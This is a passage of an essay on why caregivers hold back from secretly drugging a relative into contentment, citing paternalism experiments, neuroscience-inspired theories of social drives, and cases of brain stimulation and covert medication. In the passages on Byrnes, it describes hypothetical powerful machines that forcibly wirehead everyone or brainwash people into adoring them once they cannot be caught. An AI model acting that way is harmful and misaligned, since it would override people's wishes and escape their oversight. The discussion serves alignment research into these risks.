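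The libertarian paternalists are the best evidence here that some people refuse to override another person's choice. They thought the worker would be better off with the $4, so concern about harm can't explain why they didn't give it to him. The people in the last row also care about his freedom, since they would help him make an informed choice that they thought was the worse one. Together these two groups make up 47.1% of the spectators.

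The welfarists who thought the lottery was better for the worker also left his choice alone, but for a different reason. They thought he would be worse off with the $4. Like Clare with the harmful pill, they would interfere if they came to believe it would do him good. Someone who saw only what people did when they could restrict the choice would have grouped these welfarists with the libertarian paternalists.

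Each spectator made only one of the three decisions, so these shares depend on an assumption about how the same person would have made the other two. For instance, the researchers had to assume that everyone who would take away the choice would also have given information. That seems reasonable, but respect for freedom may not explain all of the 34.4%. Some spectators may have been unwilling to be responsible for a stranger missing out on $10. By leaving him alone or telling him the odds, they could leave the final decision to him. The third group did not have that option, so a wish to avoid responsibility would produce much the same answers as respect for his freedom.

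The amounts were also small. A spectator might let someone lose $4 out of respect for that person's independence, but take away the choice if the person were about to lose their house. One small bonus can't show whether the spectator was following a rule or would intervene if the benefit were large enough.

The third of spectators who took away the worker's choice gave him what he would have wanted with the right information. A contentment pill would not meet that standard if the father would refuse it even when fully informed, so some of these spectators might not have given it to him.

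### What the chooser would have liked

Spectators' own tastes seem to have influenced their judgment of what was good for the worker. In the group that had to choose for him, about 80% of those less willing to take risks themselves gave him the $4, compared with 59% of those more willing. All of them knew he would have wanted it.

In *What motivates paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) found something similar in a laboratory experiment with students, where the choices were about time instead of risk. Bartling and colleagues report that the students often removed the impatient options from another person's set of choices and projected their own attitude to waiting onto that person. The students still tended to leave the other person some choice.

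This kind of projection could turn a caring person into a wireheader who believes she is doing nothing wrong. Suppose Ruth would happily take the pill if she were widowed. She may assume that her father would too, once he understood it, and put it in his coffee. She cares about what is really good for him, but she judges it by her own preferences. Clare could make the opposite mistake and keep the pill from a father who would have been glad of it.

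Ruth might correct her mistake if her father told her what he wanted. *Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann, 2024) tested whether knowing another person's preference has this effect. In the experiment, one participant could either let another choose between €15 for certain and a lottery worth €16 on average, or impose one of the two options on him. In one version, the first participant learned which option the other would have picked with full information.

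That information did change what deciders imposed, but their own preferences influenced them to a similar extent. Grossmann fitted a simple model in which a decider values each option as

*W* = *φU* + (1 − *φ*)*V*

where *U* is 1 if she prefers that option herself and 0 if she doesn't, and *V* is the same for the other person. If *φ* were 0 she would care only about what he wanted, and if it were 1 only about what she would have wanted in his place. Grossmann's estimate was about one-third. A decider who liked the lottery, choosing for someone who wanted the €15, would therefore value the €15 at about 0.67 and the lottery at 0.33.

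The model doesn't explain why deciders imposed the €15 more readily than the lottery. When deciders knew that both people preferred the €15, they imposed it in 79.6% of cases. When they knew that both preferred the lottery, they imposed it in only 52.2%, so nearly half the time they chose an option neither person wanted. Grossmann suggests that deciders may be trying to spare the other person regret. Similarly, a woman might take an experimental antidepressant herself but not dare to give it to her father. Her reluctance would in a way be concern for his real good, but it might disappear once the drug had a long safety record.

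### Ignorance as a reason to interfere

Grossmann mainly wanted to know whether people interfere less when the other person understands his options. The deciders always knew the odds of the lottery, but the other person might not. In the first experiment, the other person could watch the lottery play out a set number of times before choosing. In the second, he either knew the odds or knew nothing about them.

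Full knowledge reduced interference by more than 60%, so the deciders resembled the carers who hide medicine from patients they think can't judge the matter.

A secret pill complicates this because the daughter hasn't told her father what is in his coffee. She could then use the ignorance she created as a reason to decide for him. Grossmann looked for a milder form of this in the second experiment by letting deciders choose what information to send. They could stay silent, but they couldn't send anything false.

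When participants were free to choose whether to inform a stranger, about 80% told him what he needed to know. Those who imposed an option on him were 29.7 percentage points less likely to inform him, and those who believed his mistake would lead him to the option they preferred were 13.4 points less likely. But only about 3.3% seemed to withhold or provide information strategically to justify interfering.

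Staying silent about a lottery is still very different from lying about a brother's affection or a dead husband at the cottage. Telling the truth about the lottery also helped the other person get what he wanted, but the truth about the cottage would probably have upset the woman who asked.

### A stranger and a father

None of these studies let participants change another person's mood secretly and reliably, and none involved someone the participants loved. Weijers's study came closest to this subject because its machine replaces a dull or unhappy life with a pleasant one, but Boris was imaginary and free to choose. The spectators in Bartling and colleagues' experiments had power over a real person, but only over his bonus.

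Bartling and colleagues ask whether people would decide differently as parents. The answer could go either way, but there are reasons to expect fewer people to interfere. A daughter may respect her father's wishes more than a stranger's, and she knows far better what they are. He may have told her what he thinks of people who drink to forget. She also has to go on talking to him afterwards while keeping the secret.

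But the spectators who let a stranger lose $4 in these experiments never had to see or hear him. The carers who sedated babies or lied to people with dementia were mostly trying to stop distress they could hear. A woman who would never take away a stranger's choice of bonus might feel differently after her father had told her on two hundred evenings that the days were long.

To find out, researchers would have to give caregivers a harmless, effective drug, convince them it was both, and secretly count how many used it on someone who hadn't agreed. The deception would be as bad as the behavior under study, and an ethics committee would almost certainly refuse. A questionnaire could instead describe the drug and ask people whether they would give it to a parent, a friend or a stranger, with and without that person's consent. People might not know what they would do, but their answers would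 separate Weijers's question about what is good for Boris from the question of whether anyone else may decide that for him.

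## What values could hold people back, and how would they work?

In the second bonus experiment, about a third of the spectators seemed to think the worker would be better off with the $4 but still wouldn't impose it on him. The experiment doesn't show why. Clare's restraint could also have several explanations. Suppose she has an effective, untraceable pill and leaves it in the drawer. She might dread the look on her father's face if he knew. She might want him to get what he wants, and he wouldn't want the pill. She might love taking him to the garden centre and see no connection between that and a pill. Or she might think she has no right to alter his mind.

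Each of these could count as a value, though the first is doubtful. They lead to different behaviour when the details change, for instance if her father asks for the pill or half the street is giving it to their parents. Nobody has tested the theories behind them on caregivers with such a pill. The arguments for these theories rely mostly on everyday examples, introspection and how learning algorithms work.

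### Two ways to stop feeling bad

Clare feels worse when her father sounds miserable and better when he laughs. Steven Byrnes calls this Sympathy Reward. In *Social drives 1* he treats a reward as a brain signal that makes whatever the person was just thinking about seem good and worth pursuing. A thought alone can trigger the signal, without the person seeing anyone else. One of his examples is somebody who realises that a confusing remark an hour ago was really a compliment.

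Byrnes uses a spider to explain why brains might work this way. Genes can build a detector for a big spider in front of you, but not for one you only have reason to think is nearby. If you felt bad only when you saw the spider, you could feel better by shutting your eyes, which wouldn't help you avoid it. He proposes that the brain generalises from the first situation to the second, so that believing a spider is nearby feels bad too. For the same reason, Clare doesn't cheer up the moment she puts the phone down.

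People might also feel better if they stopped thinking about someone who is suffering. *Social drives 1* points out that sympathy therefore gives them a motive to avoid that person as well as a motive to help. They can look away, decide that the person doesn't matter much, or convince themselves that he is fine. Byrnes finds it easy to explain why people sometimes ignore a suffering friend, but harder to explain why they don't always do so.

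The effort involved adds to the capability explanation. If Ruth only wants to stop feeling bad about her father, even a perfect pill is a fair amount of trouble, because she has to buy it, get into his kitchen and put it in his coffee. Ringing him less often would be easier. Some people who never drug an unhappy relative may have found an easier way to avoid hearing him, and we shouldn't put that down to concern for his real good.

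The people who keep ringing still have a motive to use the pill. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) says sympathy also pushes people to interfere when someone is struggling, even if that person finds meaning in the struggle. Byrnes imagines a very powerful machine with sympathy and nothing to restrain it. It could maximise pleasure by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips.

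### The packet in his hand

Byrnes thinks Approval Reward keeps people from behaving like that machine. It works like Sympathy Reward, except that the other person is thinking about you. You get a reward if your friend is pleased with you and the opposite if he is disgusted with you. As with the spider, imagining his reaction is enough. Clare pictures her father finding the packet and feels awful before she has opened it. Byrnes thinks this feeling generally outweighs the pull of sympathy.

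Clare would also get less pleasure from secretly giving her father a pill than from an open kindness. *Social drives 1* notes that people who relieve someone's suffering end up feeling better than they normally do. Byrnes attributes the extra pleasure to Approval Reward. Clare's father can thank her for taking him to see his old friends, but not for a pill he doesn't know about, and she doubts he would thank her if he knew.

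Other research supports the idea that approval is a reward in itself. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, a philosophy paper, argues that approval and disapproval have reinforced and punished behaviour since early in human history, and that norms began to spread this way. The Association for Psychological Science's *Children Motivated to Earn Social Approval Over Treats, Study Suggests* describes an experiment in which children could earn a second sticker by waiting. The researcher Gail Heyman suggests that young children who wait may not care much about the reward, and may take the offer as a sign of what adults value. Because a real adult was waiting outside the door, the experiment is weaker evidence about people who only imagine an audience.

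Approval can also push a caregiver towards wireheading. Lorena gave her child a phone in public because people stared. Clare's aunts might tell her how well her father has looked since she took charge of him, which would give her a reason to keep him looking well by any means. If five out of six families in a street quieten their babies with opium, a mother who does the same has little disapproval to fear. So we should expect Approval Reward to restrain a caregiver only where the people she admires would mind.

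This doesn't yet explain why they would mind. Part of the answer may be that one of them is her father. People generally object to others drugging them, so a daughter who wants her father to think well of her has a reason to respect his wishes that doesn't depend on local custom. Byrnes (2026) lists respect for other people's preferences among the desires that grow out of Approval Reward.

Byrnes doesn't measure how often approval outweighs sympathy, and the brain circuit that he thinks produces both rewards is a hypothesis. *Social drives 1* places it in hypothesised groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem. If neuroscientists never find them, people will still enjoy approval and dislike seeing a friend in pain. But it would cast doubt on the claim that the two feelings come from one mechanism, which is the reason to expect imagined approval to work just like imagined happiness.

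### What he would want

Kaj Sotala thinks people can care about others' wishes more directly. In *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023), he starts from the fact that we can hardly deal with anyone without predicting what they want. Two people about to carry a table each take the nearer end without discussing it. A servant predicts the wishes of a master he hates, to avoid punishment. Sotala's hypothesis is that when we care about someone, our brains also make the thought of that person getting what they want pleasant in itself.

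He has a friend who collects ball-jointed dolls. The dolls don't interest him, but he likes to think of her having them. If she lost interest in them, he would want to know so that he could please her in some other way.

If Clare cares about her father like this, giving him the pill won't appeal to her in the first place. She predicts that he wouldn't want it, so when she pictures him drugged, she isn't picturing him getting what he wants, however contented he looks. Her objection doesn't depend on anyone finding out, and she would get him the pill if he asked for it.

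The doll example is ambiguous, though. Sotala says that expecting his friend to enjoy a new doll makes him happy, which could just be Sympathy Reward. A fake doll would show the difference between caring about her enjoyment and caring about her preferences. If she paid for a rare doll, got a copy and never noticed, she would enjoy it just as much but wouldn't have what she wanted. The affectionate letters from the father's estranged brother are fakes of this kind. A daughter who forges them cares about her father's enjoyment, while one who cares about his preferences would try to get the brother to write.

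It's also unclear which preferences count. The father doesn't want anyone to drug him, but he wants to stop feeling wretched, and after a week on the pill he would probably want to stay on it. Sotala accepts that we sometimes override a young child or a mentally ill person because we assume they will later be grateful. He thinks many such judgments depend on culture and may not be objectively right or wrong. But, as with covert medication, gratitude counts for little if the drug itself produced it.

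Byrnes raised a related objection in the comments on Sotala's essay. He thought the extra component was the hard part, since it would have to distinguish brainwashing from an unpleasant experience that someone is glad of afterwards. Sotala replied that he didn't know exactly what kind of mind and reward would produce it. As evidence that the drive is simple and natural, he says that infants show something like it, and that animals learn faster once they grasp that a trainer wants something from them. But trainers usually hand out food, so the faster learning is poor evidence that animals value what others want for its own sake, even though it is good evidence that they can work out what others want.

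### Refusing a drug you would enjoy

Many people refuse a highly addictive drug even though they expect it to feel wonderful. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, explains this by distinguishing two parts of a learning system. The reward function responds to what happens, while the value function, learned from past rewards, judges plans in advance. The drug would score well on the reward function, but a person who hasn't taken it yet decides using the value function. Some people also change their future rewards to suit their present values, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant.

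Turner (2022) makes a more general argument in *Reward is not the optimization target*, and credits conversations with Quintin Pope for the insight. When you go out for pizza with friends, the first bite triggers a reward, and your brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it. Those thoughts were mostly about your friends, the shop round the corner and the slice in front of you, and few if any were about reward. So you come to care about friends and pizza. You would come to care mainly about reward only if thoughts about reward had been leading you to it.

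Pope and Turner developed this into a theory of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, uses other people's happiness as one example. A friend's smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as deciding to meet up or tell a joke.

Clare's affection for her father could have grown in the same way. He laughed at her story about the neighbour's dog, so she saves up stories for him. He liked the boats, so she takes him to the harbour. Thinking "I must raise his level of contentment" has never helped her make him smile, so that thought has little influence on her. When somebody offers her the pill, she judges it by what she already cares about, such as telling him stories and taking him to see the boats, and the pill involves neither.

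Turner thinks this is why people usually don't wirehead themselves. Someone who cares about dogs can see that he would stop looking after them if he had an electrode in his head. The argument is weaker when the electrode goes into somebody else's head. If Clare drugged herself, she might stop caring about her father, but if she drugs him, she keeps all her values and gets to see him smile. If she still doesn't do it, it must be because of something she has learned to value about him in particular. What she learns to value will depend on how she grew up. A woman who watched her mother quieten babies with syrup may have learned that this is how you look after someone.

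Turner also concedes that people care somewhat about reward itself. He thinks most would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. Similarly, Clare wouldn't keep driving to the harbour if her father had come to hate it, so his enjoyment must be part of what she values. A later note limits Turner's argument to algorithms that learn which actions to favour without first working out their consequences, whereas people can work out quite well what a pill in the coffee would do.

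Reward changes a person's values only after she has acted, as Byrnes (2025) emphasises. Suppose Clare gives in once, after a terrible evening, and her father hums all the next day. Her brain strengthens the thought that led to the humming, and giving him the pill appeals to her a little more. *Social drives 1* adds that desires last only if they go on predicting reward. If that's right, restraint based on learned values should be strongest in people who have never tried the pill, and each success should weaken it.

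### Caring about him and respecting him

These theories describe how a motive might arise, but not exactly what it is directed at. Harry Frankfurt addresses this question in *The Reasons of Love* (2004), where he describes love as a disinterested concern for the good of the person loved. A nurse who sedates a resident to get a quiet night is not acting out of love in this sense. But the definition doesn't rule out Clare giving her father the pill. If she were a hedonist, disinterested concern for his good would be a reason to do so.

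Frankfurt also thought that what we care about makes some actions unthinkable for us. The person has the strength and the opportunity to do them, but she can't bring herself to and doesn't wish she could. This fits the daughter with an absolute rule against drugging a parent, a case the formula couldn't describe well.

Stephen Darwall separates love from respect more sharply. In *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), he argues that what is good for someone is what we ought to want for them insofar as we care about them. Respect, by contrast, is a response to a person's authority over their own life. Parents can care intensely about a toddler while overruling most of what she says. If Clare treated her father that way, she might be acting out of love, but she wouldn't be respecting him.

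Respect also differs from wanting him to get what he wants. Suppose he is trying to give up drink, keeps failing and hasn't asked anyone for help. Clare could secretly water his whisky. She would be helping him do what he wants to do, so preference fulfilment gives her a reason to go ahead. Respect gives her a reason to ask him first. Many spectators in the bonus experiments seem to have felt the same way, since they were willing to tell the worker the odds but not to decide for him. (Preference fulfilment could explain this too if they gave weight to his mistaken wish for the lottery.)

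Real people presumably have several of these motives at once. The table shows what Clare would do if she had only one.

| Her only motive | Secret pill | Pill he asks for | Letters forged in his brother's name | What would weaken her restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy Reward | Uses it | Gives it | Sends them | She has none |
| Approval Reward | Refuses if he, or others she admires, would mind | Gives it if they would think well of her | Refuses if they would mind | People she admires start doing it |
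| Preference fulfilment | Refuses | Gives it | Refuses, because his brother hasn't written | Counting what he would want afterwards |
| Learned values | Probably refuses at first | Depends on what she has learned to value | Depends on the same thing | Trying it once and seeing him smile |
| Care for his real good | Depends on whether she thinks contentment is good for him | Depends on the same thing | Depends on whether she thinks a false comfort is good for him | Changing her mind about what is good for him |
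| Respect | Refuses | Leaves it up to him | Refuses | Coming to think he can't judge for himself |

Covert medication fits the rows for both respect and approval, since carers doubt the patient's judgement and their colleagues often agree to the plan. If a carer still refused to hide medicine after everyone on the ward had agreed to it, her refusal would be hard to explain by approval, unless she cared what someone outside the ward thought.

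### Is shame a value or a deterrent?

Suppose that Clare gives a value of 6 to picturing her father cheerful and −9 to picturing him with the packet in his hand. If she multiplied the −9 by a 1% chance that he finds out, it would shrink to −0.09 and she would give him the pill. But if the picture upsets her fully every time she thinks of it, she won't. An observer who saw that lowering the chance of detection made no difference to her would conclude that her values were holding her back, when in fact the thought of being caught was stopping her.

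The hardest question about the values explanation is whether this imagined shame belongs with the penalty or with the reluctance to override someone. Byrnes (2026) went back and forth on it for a long time and presents it as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The two disagree about whether a machine far more powerful than people would stay decent, but most of their evidence comes from human life.

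The pessimist begins with a theory, popular among Byrnes's colleagues, that people generally act to maximise their future prestige. A very powerful machine with that motive would brainwash people into adoring it. The pessimist then turns to Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, an image of getting caught and feeling ashamed pops into his head. According to the pessimist, this happens only because getting caught seems at least faintly possible. Someone powerful enough would see no chance of getting caught, so nothing would hold them back. Approval Reward can keep people cooperative when they have similar amounts of power and can catch and shame one another. On this view, it does little to protect a man with advanced dementia from his daughter, because he can't catch her at anything.

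The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to someone who can't possibly catch them, such as Jesus or a cartoon character. Nobody tries to win over a cartoon character by deceiving it. A person who acts with such an audience in mind is trying to be a certain sort of person, and better secrecy doesn't help with that. (A believer may think that Jesus really is watching, so the cartoon character is the cleaner example.)

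The pessimist accepts that this may work for a while, but thinks that pride fades unless people keep experiencing real approval and embarrassment. People do start to behave badly or strangely when they are cut off from others, or when nobody can check their power. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power for thirty years and, in the optimist's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. One politician is weak evidence, and many people would dispute that description of him.

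The optimist's better argument rests on what makes Byrnes ashamed. He worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't particularly mind. But disagreeing with someone in public hardly bothers him when he is confident that he's right, even though he knows they will be annoyed and think less of him. If he were afraid of disapproval, the disagreement should bother him more than the lie. The optimist concludes that Byrnes takes pride in being honest and correct, and that he fears failing at that.

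The same comparison would help with Clare. Suppose her father is easy-going and would laugh if he found the packet. If she still can't bring herself to use it, his disapproval isn't what stops her. Now suppose he is furious with her for telling him the truth about his brother. If she can bear his anger but can't bear to deceive him, she probably cares more about being honest with him than about his good opinion.

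The argument is neat, but it rests on one man's introspection. Byrnes (2026) says that he is more scrupulous about honesty and more neurotic than most people, and that his experience may not be typical. The optimist also admits that Byrnes fears failing "especially publicly but also even privately", so an audience still matters to him to some extent. Other people might find, if they were honest, that they fear failing only when others can see it.

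Byrnes tentatively concludes that some motives of this kind survive an extreme imbalance of power, but that people don't acquire them automatically. Whether they do depends on where their pride comes from. His example is Bob, who is proud of knowing about wine. Bob may have taken it up because people he admires think it impressive, or he may have loved wine first, come to admire others who love it, and ended up proud of being like them. Byrnes trusts the second route more. Someone who starts from other people's approval tends to learn how to come across well, because he always comes across well when they approve of him, but he isn't always being honest.

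Byrnes traces his own honesty to the second route, since he hates feeling confused and loves working things out. Clare might have come to value honesty the same way, because she hated it when people kept things from her. Perhaps her parents hid her mother's illness from her when she was fifteen, and she swore never to do that to anyone. Ruth may have learned instead that relatives praise attentive daughters. Both would be ashamed if their father found a packet of pills, but only Ruth would feel much less ashamed if she were guaranteed that he never would. This account of where pride comes from is speculative, and Byrnes says he is still hazy about how the second route works.

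Shame may also have begun as fear of punishment and become a habit. Jordan and Rand (2019), in *Signaling when no one is watching*, ask why people punish wrongdoers even in anonymous, one-time encounters, where punishing can't help their reputation. They argue that people often rely on a rule of thumb about reputation carried over from ordinary life. Clare might leave the pill in her drawer because of a similar rule, which she learned around people who could judge her and now follows without checking whether anyone is watching. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* likewise describes the psychology of following norms as having many features of fast, automatic thinking. If Clare follows the rule automatically, she may not picture her father's face at all.

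It seems reasonable to call such a habit a value while it lasts, because she would act the same way even if detection were less likely. But a habit learned from experience could also fade with experience. A daughter who used the pill once might feel sick with shame for a week. By the fortieth morning, if nobody had noticed, she might put it in her father's coffee without picturing anything. If she took pride in being honest with him, she would have known each morning that she wasn't.

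## What would change if effective tools were easy to get?

The closest thing Ruth and Clare could buy for their father today might lift his mood a little, but it would probably make him drowsy, show up in a blood test and wear off by the evening. He hasn't agreed to take it, and his mind is sound. Each of these facts gives his daughters a reason not to put it in his coffee. The table changes these facts one at a time and gives the effect on the formula in brackets.

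| What changes | Reasons for restraint that go | Reasons that remain or appear |
|---|---|---|
| The pill always works (*q* rises) | Doubt that it is worth the trouble | People may notice such a sudden improvement |
| It has no bodily side effects (*D* falls) | Fear that he will fall or become ill | He may lose something by no longer minding his wife's death |
| Nobody can detect it (*p* falls) | Fear of the police, his doctor and his anger | Shame at the thought of his face if he knew |
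| One dose lasts for life (*c* and *p* fall) | The daily trouble and the daily risk | She can't undo it |
| He asks for it (*r* falls to zero) | Unwillingness to override or deceive him | Doubt that contentment is good for him |
| He can no longer judge for himself (*r* and *p* fall) | Most of her respect for his decision, and his own chance of catching her | Concern for his good, and relatives who might notice |

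Some of these changes affect more than one restraint. A drug without side effects is also harder to detect, because a man who feels well has little reason to see his doctor. But a drug that always works is easier to detect, at least at first. If a widower who has hardly eaten since the funeral is suddenly cheerful, his neighbours will want to know what happened. Ruth would be less likely to raise suspicion if she started with a small dose, because everyone would think he was gradually getting over his grief.

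A drug that lasts for life can carry a much lower risk of discovery than one given daily. Suppose Ruth's father has a 1% chance of finding out each time she doses his coffee. If she has to do it every morning for a year, he has about a 97% chance of catching her (1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, assuming each morning is independent). With a single permanent dose, the risk stays at 1%. She also has to decide only once, rather than every morning, when she might have second thoughts.

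But a pill that wears off makes the first dose easier to justify. Ruth could give it to him for the week of the anniversary and then stop. Once it had worn off, she could tell him and ask whether he minded, as a carer can with hidden medicine. After a permanent dose, he could never judge her choice free of the drug's effects. So we would expect a permanent drug to put off people who worry about harming the person they love and attract people who worry about getting caught.

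The father's consent would count most if he gave it before the first dose, for instance by telling both daughters years earlier that he would want the pill if their mother died first.

His judgement would probably fade over several years, so Ruth would have no clear point at which she could start deciding for him. The pill might also make him seem less capable than he is, since a man who no longer minds about anything may stop opening his post. Ruth would then find it easier to believe that he couldn't run his own life, and so to keep drugging him.

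### Why restraint might weaken

The most common objection to drugging a relative is probably that it's dangerous, which is a convenient objection because hardly anyone will argue with it. A harmless pill would remove that objection, and some people would turn out to have no other reason to object.

Few daughters would begin by secretly drugging their father for life. Ruth might start with a sleeping tablet he had agreed to take, then a few months later give him a stronger one without saying what it was, and on the day of the memorial service give him something to keep him calm. Each step seems small compared with the one before, and each time he seems better for it. If her friends admitted to doing the same, she would also fear disapproval less. But secret habits can't change what people find acceptable until somebody talks about them, so the practice might spread first where carers can already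 discuss hiding medicine, as on some dementia wards.

Tired carers would have the strongest motives, and the history of opium syrups suggests that affection wouldn't always stop them. If the pill were already in the kitchen cupboard, a daughter whose father wakes her four times a night could give it to him at three in the morning, when her resolve was weakest. At present she would have to find a supplier first, which gives her time to reconsider.

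If effective drugs were easy to get, a father would be safe only if everyone around him chose not to drug him. If four relatives have keys to his house, each is 90% likely to refrain, and they decide independently, the chance that all four refrain is only about 66%.

### Why it might hold

Clare saves up her story about the neighbour's dog because she wants to make her father laugh. If a pill made him laugh at anything, she could no longer tell from his laughter that he liked the story. Many people want this kind of honest response from those they love, and a stronger pill would interfere with it more. This objection could therefore grow as drugs improve, even as fear of side effects shrinks.

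Wanting honest reactions wouldn't restrain everybody. A carer who only wants a quiet night doesn't need her father's silence to be sincere. A chemist might also make a subtler pill that relieved a man's misery but left him able to be bored by a bad story. Clare would then still have her honest audience, and would have to decide whether she minded his not grieving.

People would also consider that someone might give the pill to them. Ruth will be old one day, and her children will have keys to her house. If the pill were cheap, she might want a test for it, a law against giving it secretly and a written record of what she would and wouldn't accept. Because people would want tests, a drug that was undetectable at first might not stay that way for long. These safeguards would most help people who could ask for them. A baby or a man with advanced dementia would need someone else to ask, and that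 person might be the relative who has the pill.

Secret use would damage trust well beyond the families where it happened. Once everyone knew that such a pill existed, Clare might hear a father say he was feeling better and wonder whether Ruth had drugged him. He might wonder whether something was in his coffee. Families and governments therefore have a good reason to forbid secret use, but this is a weaker reason for Ruth to refrain, because one more secret dose would do little harm to general trust as long as nobody found out.

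### Asking to be a little happier

Some doctors already control a patient's mood with a device. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical impulses to particular parts of the brain. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a 33-year-old German with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, whose electrodes were in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. When he went to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried several settings and asked him to rate how he felt from 1 to 10.

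At one volt the man rated his well-being about 2 and his anxiety 8. At four volts his well-being reached 10 and his anxiety disappeared. Five volts felt "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety jumped to 7. They settled on three volts, which left him feeling roughly normal. The next day he asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up before he went home, because he felt he needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks, but Synofzik refused.

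Raising the voltage would have been easy, although it would have drained the battery faster. The man had asked for the increase, so Synofzik wouldn't have been overriding his wishes. Synofzik was in a similar position to the one Clare would be in if her father learned all about the pill and asked for it. He told the man that permanent rapture might not be healthy, and that people should leave room for their moods to rise and fall so they can enjoy good events.

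In their 2012 paper on the case, Synofzik and two colleagues objected that nobody had shown that raising someone's happiness in this way benefited the patient, and that it cost a great deal. They didn't claim it was necessarily unethical. Nautilus puts the price of the system at $20,000, with another $50,000 to $100,000 for the operation and hospital care. Better evidence and cheaper devices would remove those objections. Synofzik's point about enjoying good events might survive, since it concerns what life at full voltage would be like. The patient seems not to have accepted that point. He soon stopped coming for check-ups and may have found a more willing doctor.

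In another case, a psychiatrist took happiness away from a patient. Schermer (2011), in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, discusses a young woman whom Damiaan Denys was treating for obsessive-compulsive disorder. One setting of her device made her very happy but left her compulsions unchanged. She begged him to leave it alone because she finally felt well. Denys said his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and he switched the device off.

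Schermer doesn't find that argument convincing on its own, because people disagree about the goals of medicine and some definitions of health include happiness. She thinks Denys was probably justified for a different reason, which is that if the woman's compulsions still kept her from having a job or friends, her life might be going no better even though she felt wonderful. But if the woman understood all this and still judged that her life went better with the current on, Schermer accepts that it did, and asks whether it would be paternalistic to make her go on suffering.

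The woman might have judged differently with the device off, so we need to know which of her judgements counts. Schermer accepts approval given afterwards, provided that the person knows how the change came about. Other philosophers she cites accept only approval given beforehand. A secretly drugged father hasn't approved beforehand, and although he may be delighted with his new outlook, he doesn't know what caused it. Ruth would have to tell him before Schermer would accept his approval.

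Denys and Synofzik show that some people will withhold happiness from a patient who wants it, even when they could easily provide it. But both were doctors with professional rules and reputations to consider, and neither had to listen to the patient at home.

In an American case from 1986, also described in Nautilus, doctors implanted an electrode in a middle-aged woman's brain to treat chronic pain and let her control the current. She found the stimulation erotic and kept turning it up almost to full power. Over the next two years she spent whole days at it, lost interest in her husband and children, neglected to wash and repeatedly suffered an irregular heartbeat. She had an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. Her family eventually pressed her to get help.

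If her family had wanted only her pleasure, they might have let her continue. They evidently wanted something else, and it would be natural for them to want her back. They also had good reason to worry about her heart, and she couldn't help them as a wife and mother while she stayed in her room all day. A device that gave her the same pleasure while she went on making dinner would be a much harder test of their values.

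### Love from a pill

The main issue with love drugs is the lack of a real response. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Should you take ecstasy to improve your marriage?* (2012) defines them broadly as any chemicals that act on the brain to improve a loving relationship. That includes wine over a romantic dinner, and can include antidepressants if one partner's depression is harming the marriage. In their book *Love Drugs*, the bioethicists Brian Earp and Julian Savulescu argue that such drugs might help couples. According to Freethink's *The case for love-enhancing drugs*, they add that we can't be sure, because almost all medical research measures a drug's effect on an individual, not on the relationship. Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu expect both good and bad results if love becomes a medical matter, and want careful regulation.

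Most people seem wary of using drugs to revive love. Lantian, Boudesseul and Cova (2023), in *Prescription for Love*, asked 186 French and Peruvian students about somebody who no longer loves a partner of ten years as much as before. In one version the person takes a pill that is "100% reliable", and in the other has psychological therapy. Both treatments succeed. The students rated how morally justified the decision was from 1 to 7, giving the pill an average of 2.7 and therapy 3.6. The low rating for therapy suggests that some of them disliked any deliberate attempt to revive love. They also found the stories unrealistic, giving them an average of 2.1 out of 7 for realism.

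A second study, with 693 people on Mechanical Turk, specified that the partner had agreed beforehand. People still judged the pill less favorably than therapy, partly because they thought the resulting love would be less authentic, less intense and less durable. The objection to inauthentic love could remain however much the pill improved. The other two objections are doubts about whether the pill works, and they might disappear if couples who took it were visibly still in love ten years later. The disapproval that Lantian and colleagues found therefore seems to mix values with doubts about the pill's effectiveness, and their results don't show how much disapproval would remain without those doubts.

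The people in these stories take the pill themselves, and their partners know about it. A wife who secretly gave it to her husband would probably be acting largely for her own sake, and whenever he was tender she would have reason to suspect that the pill was the cause. The wish for a real response should restrain her more than it restrains Ruth, who wants her father to stop crying and doesn't need him to do it out of affection for her.

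### A secret in the water supply

At least one philosopher has argued for secretly changing people's minds through moral bioenhancement, which means improving their moral attitudes or motives biologically, for instance with a drug that increases empathy. Others had argued that it should be compulsory if nothing else could prevent "ultimate harm", a catastrophe that wipes out humanity or makes life not worth living. In *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*, Crutchfield (2019) assumes that it is necessary, safe and effective, and argues that if it should be compulsory, people should receive it without knowing. He suggests adding it to vaccines or the public water supply.

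Crutchfield argues that if people knew about the programme, some would avoid it, making the catastrophe more likely. The authorities would have to fine or imprison those who refused, which would restrict their liberty further, and people who could afford the fines could still avoid the programme. Anyone who hated the idea would also suffer from knowing that it had been done to them. Crutchfield admits that secrecy reduces transparency and that discovery might damage trust badly enough to destabilise society.

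The programme's purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, not to make the recipients feel good, so it isn't wireheading. But Ruth could make almost the same argument about suffering. Her father would be miserable if he knew about the pill, so she might think it kinder not to tell him.

Alexander Zambrano replied in *Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy* that people who knew about the treatment could decide whether to embrace or reject their new values, according to Austin-Eames's *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?* (2023). Crutchfield answered in *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (2019) that a treatment people could reject in this way wouldn't work. Austin-Eames doubts that people could reject their new values, because if you learned that somebody had manipulated you into wanting to help your family, you would probably still want to help them. But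 he thinks people who know about the programme can at least refuse to take part and accept the penalty, unlike people who don't know about it.

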